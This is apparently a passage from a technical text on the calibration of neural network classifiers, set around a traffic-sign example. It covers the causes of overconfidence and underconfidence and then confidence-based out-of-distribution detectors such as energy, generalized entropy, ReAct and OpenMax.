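In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) examined how margins affect calibration during training. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, on CIFAR-10 using five optimisers (methods for updating the weights). Alongside ECE they measured sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction of weight change where it curves most. On the training images, ECE and sharpness rose together, peaked at about the same time and fell together. The average correlation between them was 0.63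 to 0.92, depending on the optimiser.

Morosini and colleagues explain this with a bound that depends on the margins. For K classes and margins m,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of exp(−m)

Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the ECE on those images is also at least 1/K times the same average, so the ECE and the average must shrink together. The average also limits sharpness, provided the logits are not too sensitive to changes in the weights.

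At this stage the training ECE measures only underconfidence, because accuracy is 1 and confidence is slightly lower. Growing margins remove this underconfidence, but they make confidence too high on new images, where accuracy is lower. A few errors can matter a lot because of the exponential. A correctly classified image with a margin of 6 adds 0.002 to the sum used to compute the average, while a misclassified one with a margin of −6 adds 403.

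The bound is too loose to give much information about the ECE on test images. Every misclassified image adds at least 1 to that sum, so with ten classes and a test error of 20%, the bound is at least 1.8, while ECE can never exceed 1.

The gap between training and test calibration was largest with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the components of each update. In the small networks, Muon brought the training ECE close to zero while the test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large margins Muon produces on training images. But in their separate experiment, a 20-layer network had a test ECE of 0.065 when trained with Muon and 0.081 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and variation between runs could account for the difference. These results therefore don't show that Muon generally makes networks more overconfident than other optimisers do.

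The 20-layer experiment also suggests that large margins do less harm if they stay large when the image changes slightly. Morosini and colleagues added two penalties to cross-entropy. One penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under a small, deliberately chosen distortion of the image, and the other penalises margins that are very sensitive to the pixels. With both penalties, the test ECE of training with Muon fell from 0.065 to 0.019, and accuracy rose slightly. With another optimiser, whose ECE was already 0.020, it fell by only 0.003. All of these experiments used small image tasks, partly because measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation for large networks.

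### Is model size to blame?

The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) presents the common view that the high capacity of modern networks is the underlying cause of miscalibration. A network with enough parameters can fit every training image, and its margins can then grow without limit.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a classifier can be overconfident without excess capacity. They analysed logistic regression in the most favourable case, where a logistic model generated the labels and there are many more examples n than parameters d. In the limit where n and d grow in proportion, the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. When d/n is small, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n.

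A classifier becomes overconfident because random variation in the training data turns the fitted weights away from their true direction. Part of every fitted logit is therefore noise, and the true logit is on average closer to zero than the fitted one. The true logit also varies among inputs that have the same fitted logit. Since the curve that converts logits to probabilities flattens as it approaches 1, this variation further lowers the average probability of being correct. Overconfidence depends on the shape of this curve, and Bai and colleagues constructed a different one that made the classifier underconfident, though only for confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

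In simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was always overconfident, and more so with fewer examples. Bai and colleagues also found it overconfident when they trained it on 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes. Each image had 3,072 pixel values, so the classifier had about 15,000 weights, still fewer than the number of images.

These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. In Bai and colleagues' formula, the error grows with the number of parameters per example, and a model large enough to separate its training data has no finite best weights. But a model can be overconfident without being excessively large, so choosing a smaller network is an unreliable remedy. Bai and colleagues assume training without any penalty on the weights, and they note that a penalty would generally reduce the calibration error in their model.

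Like growing margins, this error affects predictions throughout the domain, so it is not a learning failure. It may still be worse for rare signs. The last layer of a traffic-sign classifier has perhaps a few hundred weights per class, so a sign with 200 training images may have fewer images than weights.

### Images that do not fit their labels

Some training images match their labels poorly. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A person might reasonably put the probability of "horse" at about a half, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's confidence in the label rises, so training pushes that confidence higher, to 0.95 in the example.

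Wrong labels can have the same effect. Suppose the training set contains 100 nearly identical pictures of worn 80 km/h signs, ten of them wrongly labelled "50". If the network produces the same output for all 100, the lowest average loss it can reach is 0.33, by giving "80" a probability of 0.90 and "50" a probability of 0.10. A large network can get the loss close to zero by memorising the ten mislabelled pictures. It might learn to associate a scratch or a patch of sky in each one with "50". The network may then confidently misread an 80 sign on the road as a 50 if the sign has a similar scratch.

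This is a learning failure, because the network has learned a false relation between image and sign for inputs inside the operating domain. The affected region may be very small, so a test set could easily contain no examples from it.

The proposed remedy treats an image's logits as a vector with a length and a direction. An earlier method, LogitNorm, keeps the length constant during training, so the loss can fall only if the direction improves. *Typicalness-Aware Learning* argues that training on unusual images can still move the direction too far towards their labels. Its method rates how typical each image is by comparing the mean and variance of its features with those of up to 20,000 images the network has classified correctly. It then sets the length of the logit vector, from 10 for the most typical images to 100 for the least typical.

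Giving unusual images longer logit vectors reduces their influence on the direction. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.1 when the vector has length 1. At length 10, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31, so training continues to adjust the direction. At length 100, the gap is 10 and the loss is 0.00005, so training barely adjusts it. Less typical images also receive more ordinary cross-entropy training, which can lower their loss through length as well as direction. After training, the method discards the length and computes confidence from the direction alone.

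The evidence concerns ranking more than calibration. The main measure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the method lowered this from 0.100 to 0.091. In another comparison, the full method scored 0.094 and a version with a fixed length instead of a variable one scored 0.100, so distinguishing unusual images did seem to help. A competing method did better, at 0.070, perhaps partly because its network was more accurate, and combining the two gave 0.073. These results support treating unusual images differently, but they don't show how much of a network's overconfidence such images cause.

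### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is misleading elsewhere. The labels are correct and every image may be typical of its class, but the feature happens to appear with that class in the collected images, like the trees behind every picture of the warning sign in the earlier example.

Soudry and colleagues' result shows how such a feature can come to dominate. Suppose a linear classifier must distinguish deer warning signs, always photographed in front of trees, from roadworks signs, always photographed in front of buildings. One feature is +1 for the deer symbol and −1 for the roadworks symbol. The other is +2 for trees and −2 for buildings, because the background fills more of the picture. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weight vector that achieves a given margin, and here that vector's symbol and background weights are in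 the ratio 1 to 2. Multiplying each weight by its feature gives contributions in the ratio 1 to 4, so the background accounts for 80% of the logit gap.

If the gap on the training images has grown to 6, the symbol contributes 1.2 and the background 4.8. On a wooded road, a roadworks sign then gets −1.2 from its symbol and +4.8 from the trees. The classifier predicts "deer" with a gap of 3.6 and a confidence of 0.973, and it makes this mistake on every such sign. If the background feature were only as strong as the symbol, the contributions would cancel and the confidence would be 0.5. A shortcut therefore produces confident errors only if it outweighs the features that indicate the right answer.

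Held-out images often don't reveal the problem because they come from the same collection as the training images. If all the deer signs in the test set also stand in front of trees, accuracy is high, ECE is low and temperature scaling has nothing to correct. According to Hodge and colleagues, such gaps often arise because some conditions are too expensive or dangerous to record, so the training and test data may both over-represent the others.

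If the car is meant to drive on wooded roads with roadworks, this is a learning failure, specifically erroneous learning. Relying on a few features can also make the network confident about an unseen class that shares them.

### Far from the training data

A network can also be overconfident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks, a very common type. Their ReLU units leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

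The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a steadily increasing number α, which traces a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

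zₖ = α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls further and further ahead of the others as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exceptions are ties for the largest value. These are negligible unless two classes have exactly the same vₖ, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the logit gaps, but doubling α roughly restores them.

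The theorem is much less informative about real photographs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so α cannot grow far before the input stops being a valid image. The theorem also does not give a distance at which confidence becomes high. Near the training data, a small change to the image may switch many units on or off and alter which class gains. Some realistic changes even move the input toward the origin, as darkening a picture of a sign does if black has the value 0.

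Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% for at least about 99% of the images. But scaling by 8.1 and clipping sets nearly nine tenths of the pixel values to the maximum, so these images look nothing like photographs from a car's camera.

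Confidence was less extreme on real pictures of other things. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on pictures from CIFAR-100. The last two averages are still far too high, because most of those pictures belong to none of the network's classes.

Scaled noise lies outside the operating domain and has no correct class, so high confidence on it is not a learning failure. If the network misclassifies a rare sign that lies inside the domain but differs greatly from all the training images, the cause is insufficient learning. The theorem does not establish whether the network's confidence in such an error will be high.

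Changing a network or its training can lower its confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that, far enough from the training data, this class is more probable than any of the original ones. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, which they altered to make the networks as confident as possible. For CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on ordinary noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes, without increasing the test error. It left average confidence unchanged at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 images, which are much more like the training data.

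## How training makes a classifier underconfident

A classifier is underconfident when the gaps between its logits are too small for how often it is right. This can happen because training ended too soon or because a penalty kept the weights small. Some popular training methods also lower confidence deliberately, usually to counter the overconfidence that growing logit gaps cause. Underconfidence from too little learning can be a learning failure, but underconfidence from these methods is not, because they affect predictions throughout the operating domain.

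### Too little learning

A network can classify an image correctly long before its logits are far apart, because the prediction depends only on which logit is largest. If a two-class network gets 95% of new images right but its typical logit gap is only 1, its typical confidence is about 0.73, which is 0.22 too low. More training would widen the gap and raise its confidence.

The same happens in Berta and colleagues' simple two-class problem if the weight vector is half the length needed for calibration. The classifier then has a confidence of 0.88 on inputs with a gap of 2, but it classifies 98% of them correctly.

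Small logit gaps lower confidence more when there are many classes, because each wrong class takes some of the probability. If the correct class has a logit 4 higher than the only other class, its confidence is 0.98. With the same gap over each of 42 other traffic signs, its confidence is only 0.57.

Stopping early does not always cause underconfidence. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) proves that, with enough data, stopping the training of a large enough two-class network at a suitable time brings its probabilities close to the true ones, as it does in logistic regression. A network becomes underconfident if training ends before that point.

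A single class can still be at this early stage when the network is well trained on the others. A sign with 200 of 40,000 training images contributes about half a percent of the loss at first, so it has little influence on the weights until the network has fitted most of the other images. If training ends soon after that, the gaps for this sign may still be small. This could explain the rare sign that Hodge and colleagues describe as missing from the model.

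Low confidence on a rare sign can be accurate, however. If the logits for "30" and "80" are nearly equal and the network picks the right one half the time, its confidence should be about 0.5. It is underconfident only if the slightly higher logit usually belongs to the right sign. That seems to have been the case in the active-search study, where very low probabilities still helped to find rare signs. With longer training, the network may instead memorise its few images of the sign and become overconfident on new ones, so a shortage of data can lead to either error.

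### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay can have the same effect as stopping early, because it keeps the weights small. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) derived exact formulas for logistic regression when the number of examples is comparable to the number of input features. A suitable penalty on the weights reduces the classifier's overconfidence, and a stronger one makes it underconfident. An extreme penalty shrinks every weight to almost nothing, so the classifier reports a confidence of about 0.5 for every example, even if its predictions are still mostly right.

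Berta and colleagues prove for a similar model that the penalty that minimizes calibration error generally differs from the one that best separates the classes. A developer who chooses the penalty for accuracy may therefore get an overconfident or underconfident classifier.

A very strong penalty can prevent a deep network from learning. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) reports that a decay rate of 0.003 overwhelmed the updates from the training images after about 50 epochs, leading to a trivial solution. If all logits shrink to zero, each of 43 signs gets a probability of 1/43. The classifier is then no more accurate than chance, so its low confidence is justified.

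The clearest evidence that weight decay causes underconfidence comes from graph neural networks, which are typically underconfident. They classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations, by combining each item's data with its neighbours' data. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, attribute part of the underconfidence to weight decay on the final layer, which turns features into logits.

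At the best weights for a given penalty, the influence of the training examples exactly balances the penalty. For class i, this means

wᵢ = (1/λ) · Σᵤ (yᵤᵢ − pᵤᵢ) · hᵤ

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay and hᵤ is the features of training example u. The label yᵤᵢ is 1 if the example belongs to class i and 0 otherwise, and pᵤᵢ is the probability the network gives that class. If the network were fully confident in every correct label, every term in the sum would be zero, and so would the weights. The network must therefore be less than fully confident on its training examples, even if it classifies all of them correctly. With a larger λ, the same weights require larger differences between labels and probabilities.

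Huang and colleagues also prove that weight decay acts like a temperature of 1/(1 − ηλ) at each training step, where η is the step size, but this effect is tiny. With η = 0.015 and λ = 0.0005, which they used on one dataset, the temperature is 1.0000075, and a thousand such steps compound to less than 1.01. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas their experiments used Adam, which rescales each update. The balance at the end of training is a better explanation for the underconfidence.

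In experiments on four citation datasets, lowering the final-layer weight decay from 0.005 changed the networks from underconfident to confident and improved their calibration.

Their full method also moves each test item's features slightly towards the weights of its predicted class, which raises confidence directly. On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers in seven classes, the two changes together reduced ECE from 0.135 to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at about 82%. Across datasets and two types of network, either change alone gave an ECE about a quarter lower on average than temperature scaling did.

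The balance equation also applies to the last layer of an image classifier, but there the penalty often has more overconfidence to counteract, as in the networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

### Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the labels. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target for the correct class becomes

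1 − α + α/K

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has a target of 0.01. The network matches these targets when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. The loss is then 0.50. A gap of 10 would raise the loss to 0.90, so training does not keep widening the gap.

If the network's confidence on new images is 0.91, it is underconfident by 0.06 when 97% of its predictions are correct and overconfident by 0.06 when only 85% are. Developers choose α, the amount of smoothing, before they know how accurate the network will be, so label smoothing can improve calibration or worsen it. The method is still so common on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, that some papers use it without mentioning it, according to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective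 Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024).

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. An image blended from 70% of a "50" sign and 30% of an "80" sign has a target of 0.7 for "50" and 0.3 for "80". If these were the only two classes, the loss would be lowest, at 0.61, with a logit gap of 0.85. A gap of 6 would give a loss of 1.80. Similar images tend to get similar logits, so the smaller gaps probably carry over to ordinary images, although a network that could perfectly recognise blended images might still be very confident on ordinary ones.

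Focal loss keeps the original labels but reduces the weight of images on which the network is already confident. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

Under focal loss with γ = 2, an image whose correct class gets probability p = 0.9 contributes only a hundredth of its ordinary log loss, so training does little to raise p further. Focal loss also changes which probability minimizes the loss. If there are two classes and 90% of a group of identical images belong to one of them, log loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 0.90, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69.

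*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* nonetheless recommends focal loss as a remedy for overconfidence. This is reasonable if the network would otherwise memorise its training images, because focal loss then offsets the resulting overconfidence. It could make a network that was already close to calibrated underconfident.

### Averaging several networks

Developers often train several networks and combine them into an ensemble by averaging their probabilities. The ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the class. Yet the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. An ensemble of calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident, although averaging tends to improve calibration when the networks are overconfident.

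Suppose five networks each distinguish two signs with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, and their errors are independent. An ensemble that averages their probabilities predicts the sign that most of them choose, which is right 94% of the time. Its confidence is 0.80 when all five agree, but 0.56 when they split three to two. Its average confidence is 0.69, which is 0.25 below its accuracy. Averaging would change nothing if the five networks were identical, and the effect is smaller in practice because real networks learn from the same images and so make many of the same errors.

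### Newer image classifiers

Underconfidence also occurs in some of the most accurate image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer architectures (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer, or ViT) on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but had higher calibration errors, and their reliability diagrams showed that they were underconfident. For example, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

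Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of ConvNeXt to 0.016 and of ViT to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore came from general underconfidence, which a single temperature could correct.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. As the corruptions became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

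Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence under a distribution shift. In the newer models, this partly cancelled their initial underconfidence, but their confidence did not become a better predictor of their errors. For example, a classifier might have an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on clear photographs. If these fall to 0.66 and 0.65 in fog, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01.

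Recalibration can undo this cancellation. If a temperature fitted on clear photographs raises the mean confidence by 0.09 in both conditions, the classifier is calibrated on clear photographs but overconfident by 0.08 in fog. This seems to have happened to EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and other recalibration methods also raised it at those levels. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A. Even so, the newer models had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration, including under severe shifts.

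A temperature fitted on daylight images could therefore make the car's classifier more overconfident in fog than it was before. Developers should compare calibration in each condition before and after the correction.

Hekler and colleagues did not test why the newer models were underconfident, but they suggest that the architecture, large pre-training datasets, and methods such as data augmentation and regularisation may contribute. Label smoothing and mixup are plausible causes, since Xia and colleagues list ConvNeXt among the models trained with both. But they also list the Swin Transformer, one of the older models in the comparison, so these methods alone may not explain the difference between newer and older models. Older models can be underconfident too. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) found that a pre-trained ViT, an older model, was underconfident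 at most of its layers on ImageNet.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet to four datasets of 780 to 109,309 images: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than BEiT and ViT on all four. Higher accuracy now went with lower calibration error. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose for every architecture. Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling was more reliable there than the more flexible methods that had done better on ImageNet.

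Hekler and colleagues conclude that the newer models' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly on huge numbers of similar images, not from their architecture. So a developer who adapts ConvNeXt to traffic signs can't assume that it will be underconfident, or that its calibration will improve in fog.

### Is caution harmless?

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where cautious predictions are often preferable to overconfident ones. This is true in one respect, because if a system accepts only predictions above a fixed threshold, lowering every confidence can only reduce the number of errors it accepts.

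But underconfidence also makes a system reject more correct predictions. If the car accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.95 and label smoothing has trained the network to report about 0.91, the car may flag nearly every sign, including the 97% that the network reads correctly. A driver who gets that many false alarms may well ignore the real ones. Underconfidence can also waste computation. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* studies networks that stop at an intermediate layer once their confidence is high enough. An underconfident network runs more layers even when its early answer is accurate enough.

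If confidence is too low by a similar amount everywhere, developers can easily fix these problems by lowering the threshold or fitting a temperature below 1. Uneven underconfidence, where correct predictions lose more confidence than wrong ones, is more serious.

Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing makes a network's confidence less useful for telling its errors from its correct predictions. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and another on street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, α, between runs. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the system accepted every prediction. But when at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, the system could accept almost none from the networks trained with smoothing. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, although the one trained without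 it ranked this error as much less certain than the other did.

To explain this, Xia and colleagues compared the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. For the logit of the predicted class, the difference is

α · (1 − P(error) − 1/K)

where P(error) is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a larger value pushes it down more strongly. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the value is 0.089 for a prediction that is 99% likely to be right and only 0.02 for one that is 30% likely to be right. Label smoothing therefore lowers the top logit more when the prediction is probably correct. The formula describes training, but Xia and colleagues saw the expected result on new images too. Among predictions with the same confidence, the wrong ones had higher top logits.

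The effect was larger on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same categories and accepted the most confident tenth of a ResNet's predictions. The table gives the share of these accepted predictions that were wrong.

| Training | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1.2% | 6.4% |
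| α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

A network can therefore be underconfident on average and still give its errors too much confidence compared with its correct predictions. Underconfidence causes false alarms, and if developers lower the confidence threshold to reduce them, more errors go undetected.

The remedy that Xia and colleagues recommend is logit normalisation, which *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) had tested on many trained networks. It replaces confidence with another score. After subtracting the mean from the logits, one divides the largest by a measure of their overall size:

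score = max zₖ / (Σₖ |zₖ|^p)^(1/p)

Developers choose p by testing several values on validation images.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one image logits of 6 and 4 for its top two classes and −1.25 for each of the others. The corresponding logits for another image are 12, 10 and −2.75. Softmax assigns both predictions a confidence of 0.88. Dividing each top logit by the p-norm of all ten logits, with p = 2, gives scores of 0.75 and 0.69, so the second prediction ranks lower even though its top logit is higher. In a network trained with label smoothing, the second prediction is more likely to be wrong.

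Xia and colleagues found that normalisation greatly improved the ranking of errors in networks trained with label smoothing, making it nearly as good as in ordinary networks. It made little difference to networks trained without label smoothing, in which right and wrong predictions with the same confidence had similar top logits. Developers who use a network that someone else trained should therefore check whether it was trained with label smoothing before they rely on its confidence to find errors.

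## Filters: detectors that read the classifier's own signals

Logit normalisation is one of many scores that a filter can compute from a classifier's own signals. Some filters need only the outputs of a trained classifier, others change how the network computes those outputs, and a few require the classifier to be trained differently.

For every score in this section, a higher value means the input looks more familiar. The detector flags inputs that score below a threshold.

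### Confidence, maximum logit and energy

The simplest score is the confidence itself, also called the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for detecting both errors and outliers. They found it misleading as a probability but useful for ranking inputs. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.91 on random noise, yet a real digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

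The maximum logit is the largest raw score before softmax. The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula. Here are the three scores for three inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | 3 | 3.0 |
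| 10, 9.8, 1 | 0.55 | 10 | 10.6 |

The first two inputs have the same confidence, although every logit of the second is 7 lower. The energy score reflects this difference and indicates that the second input is much less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

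The third input gets the highest energy score of the three, even though the classifier can hardly choose between two classes. This follows from the formulas:

energy score = maximum logit − log(confidence)

If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower confidence has the higher energy score. Suppose a network has learned to respond to the red ring of a speed limit sign but not to the digits, and gives each of eight speed limits a logit of 10. Its confidence is about 0.125, which is appropriate for a guess, but its energy score is 12.1. A detector that uses only energy would rate this sign as more familiar than any input in the table.

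The sign of the energy score can cause confusion. In the original convention, energy is E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), so familiar inputs have low energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues use −E as the detector score, and this is the energy score defined above. A developer who flags low values of E instead of low values of −E will flag the most familiar inputs and accept the others.

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy raises the energy score of training images. If a small training step acted directly on the logits, it would change the energy score in proportion to p − Σₖ pₖ², where p is the probability of the correct class and pₖ is the probability of class k. This quantity is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability. They also say the score is aligned with the density of the training data, which would mean rarer kinds of input score lower.

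The training loss does not guarantee that the energy score is useful. Adding 5 to every logit of an image leaves its probabilities and its loss unchanged but raises its energy score by 5. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still rank the images quite differently by energy, so the score has to be tested on each network.

The three scores can reveal different learning failures. Low confidence can reveal a failure that leaves two or more classes with similar logits, as with the unread digits. A low maximum logit or energy score can reveal one that leaves all the logits low, as might happen with a sign that has few training images. If a shortcut or a memorised wrong label makes the wrong class's logit high and much higher than the others, all three scores will be high, so none of them will reveal the failure.

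Growing weights distort the scores in different ways. Multiplying all logits by the same factor doesn't change how the maximum logit ranks images, but it can change how confidence ranks them if there are more than two classes. Suppose one image's top logit leads a single rival by 1 and the other 41 signs by 20, while another image's top logit leads all 42 other signs by 5. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.78. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.62 and 0.22, which reverses their order.

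*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) states that such rescaling should not affect how well confidence, maximum logit and energy separate outliers. With more than two classes, this is strictly true only of the maximum logit, but the difference is small in practice. In *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a benchmark of images from an industrial sorting machine, a confidence threshold accepted 62% of outliers before temperature scaling and 59% after.

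Underconfidence can cause false alarms. If training ended before the logits for a rare sign had grown, the sign's maximum logit and energy score may be low even when the prediction is right. Label smoothing causes a different problem. Among predictions with the same confidence, it gives wrong ones a higher maximum logit than right ones. Their energy scores are then higher too, so both scores make the wrong predictions look more familiar.

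### Entropy and generalized entropy

Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

The entropy H is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally probable. The detector score is −H, so high values again mean that the input is familiar. For the three inputs in the table, H is 0.004, 0.004 and 0.69. The score separates the ambiguous third input from the other two but cannot separate the first two from each other, because it is computed from the probabilities alone.

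Liu, Lochman and Zach replace it with a generalized entropy, which gives small probabilities more influence:

G = Σₖ pₖ^γ · (1 − pₖ)^γ

The recommended score is −G with γ = 0.1. G is 1.32, 1.32 and 2.12 for the three inputs, so this score cannot separate the first two either.

Its advantage comes from how it treats the classes that the network did not predict. Suppose two predictions both have a confidence of 0.99. In the first, one other class has the remaining 0.01, and in the second, ten other classes have 0.001 each. Entropy is 0.056 for the first and 0.079 for the second, while generalized entropy is 1.3 and 5.6, so the second prediction gets a much lower score. With two classes, confidence, entropy and generalized entropy would all rank predictions in the same order.

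This sensitivity can also add noise. For the 50 km/h sign at dusk, the forty least likely signs together have less than 1% of the probability but would contribute 86% of G. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore include only the largest probabilities in the sum. Including about a tenth of the classes worked best, which was 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 and would be about four of 43 traffic signs.

Generalized entropy could reveal insufficient learning when the classifier's confidence is close to 1 but it still gives small probabilities to several signs. Overconfidence shrinks these probabilities, though a small γ partly compensates for this.

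Label smoothing may distort the score more seriously. Liu, Lochman and Zach assume that the main term of the training loss is lowest when one class has all the probability, and they include label smoothing among the losses that fit this assumption. But the complete label-smoothing loss is lowest when every wrong class has the same small probability. With 43 signs, α = 0.1 and the top four probabilities in the sum, an image that the network fits perfectly then has G = 2.4. If one wrong class had all the remaining probability, G would be only 1.6. The score could therefore rate an image that the network mildly confuses between two signs as more familiar than an image of a sign it has learned well.

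### Clipping features and replacing softmax

Some filters alter the computation inside a finished network. In *ReAct* (2021), Sun, Guo and Li limit the size of the features before the network computes its logits. Each feature h becomes

min(h, c)

and the network then computes the logits as usual. Developers choose the limit c from the features of in-distribution images, for example so that 90% of the values lie below it. They can then apply confidence, energy or another score to the new logits.

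The method assumes that outliers often produce a few unusually large features, which raise a logit too far. If a feature has the value 6 and a weight of 1 for the class "50", clipping it at c = 1.5 lowers the logit for "50" by 4.5. Only the last layer has to run again, so the car could keep the original prediction and use the clipped features only for the detector.

Clipping could reveal a prediction that depends on one or two extreme features, but it is less likely to reveal a shortcut that was common in training. If every training picture of the deer sign had trees behind it, a strong response to trees is normal for that class, and clipping may leave most of that response in place.

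Clipping reduces overconfidence caused by very large features, but it can also cause underconfidence. Common signs largely determine the clipping threshold c because they make up most of the images. If the network recognises a rare sign by a strong response in a few features, clipping may remove much of the evidence for a correct prediction.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, replaces the softmax layer with one that includes an "unknown" class. Developers average the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class and fit a probability curve to the largest distances between these images and the class average. For a new image, the curve gives the probability that the image is too far from the average to belong to the class. OpenMax subtracts that share of the class's logit, adds it to the logit of the unknown class, and applies softmax.

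Suppose the logits are 10, 2 and 1, and the curve for the top class gives a probability of 0.8. Ignoring the smaller adjustments to the other classes, the top logit falls to 2, and the unknown class gets a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.994. If the curve had given 0.2 instead, the top class would have had a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.994.

Because OpenMax uses the whole pattern of logits, it can flag an image whose top logit is high but whose other logits are unusual for that class. This might reveal a speed limit sign that the network responded to only because of the red ring. But the averages also reflect mistakes the network learned. If it learned to associate trees with deer signs, the logits for a roadworks sign in front of trees could be close to the average for deer signs.

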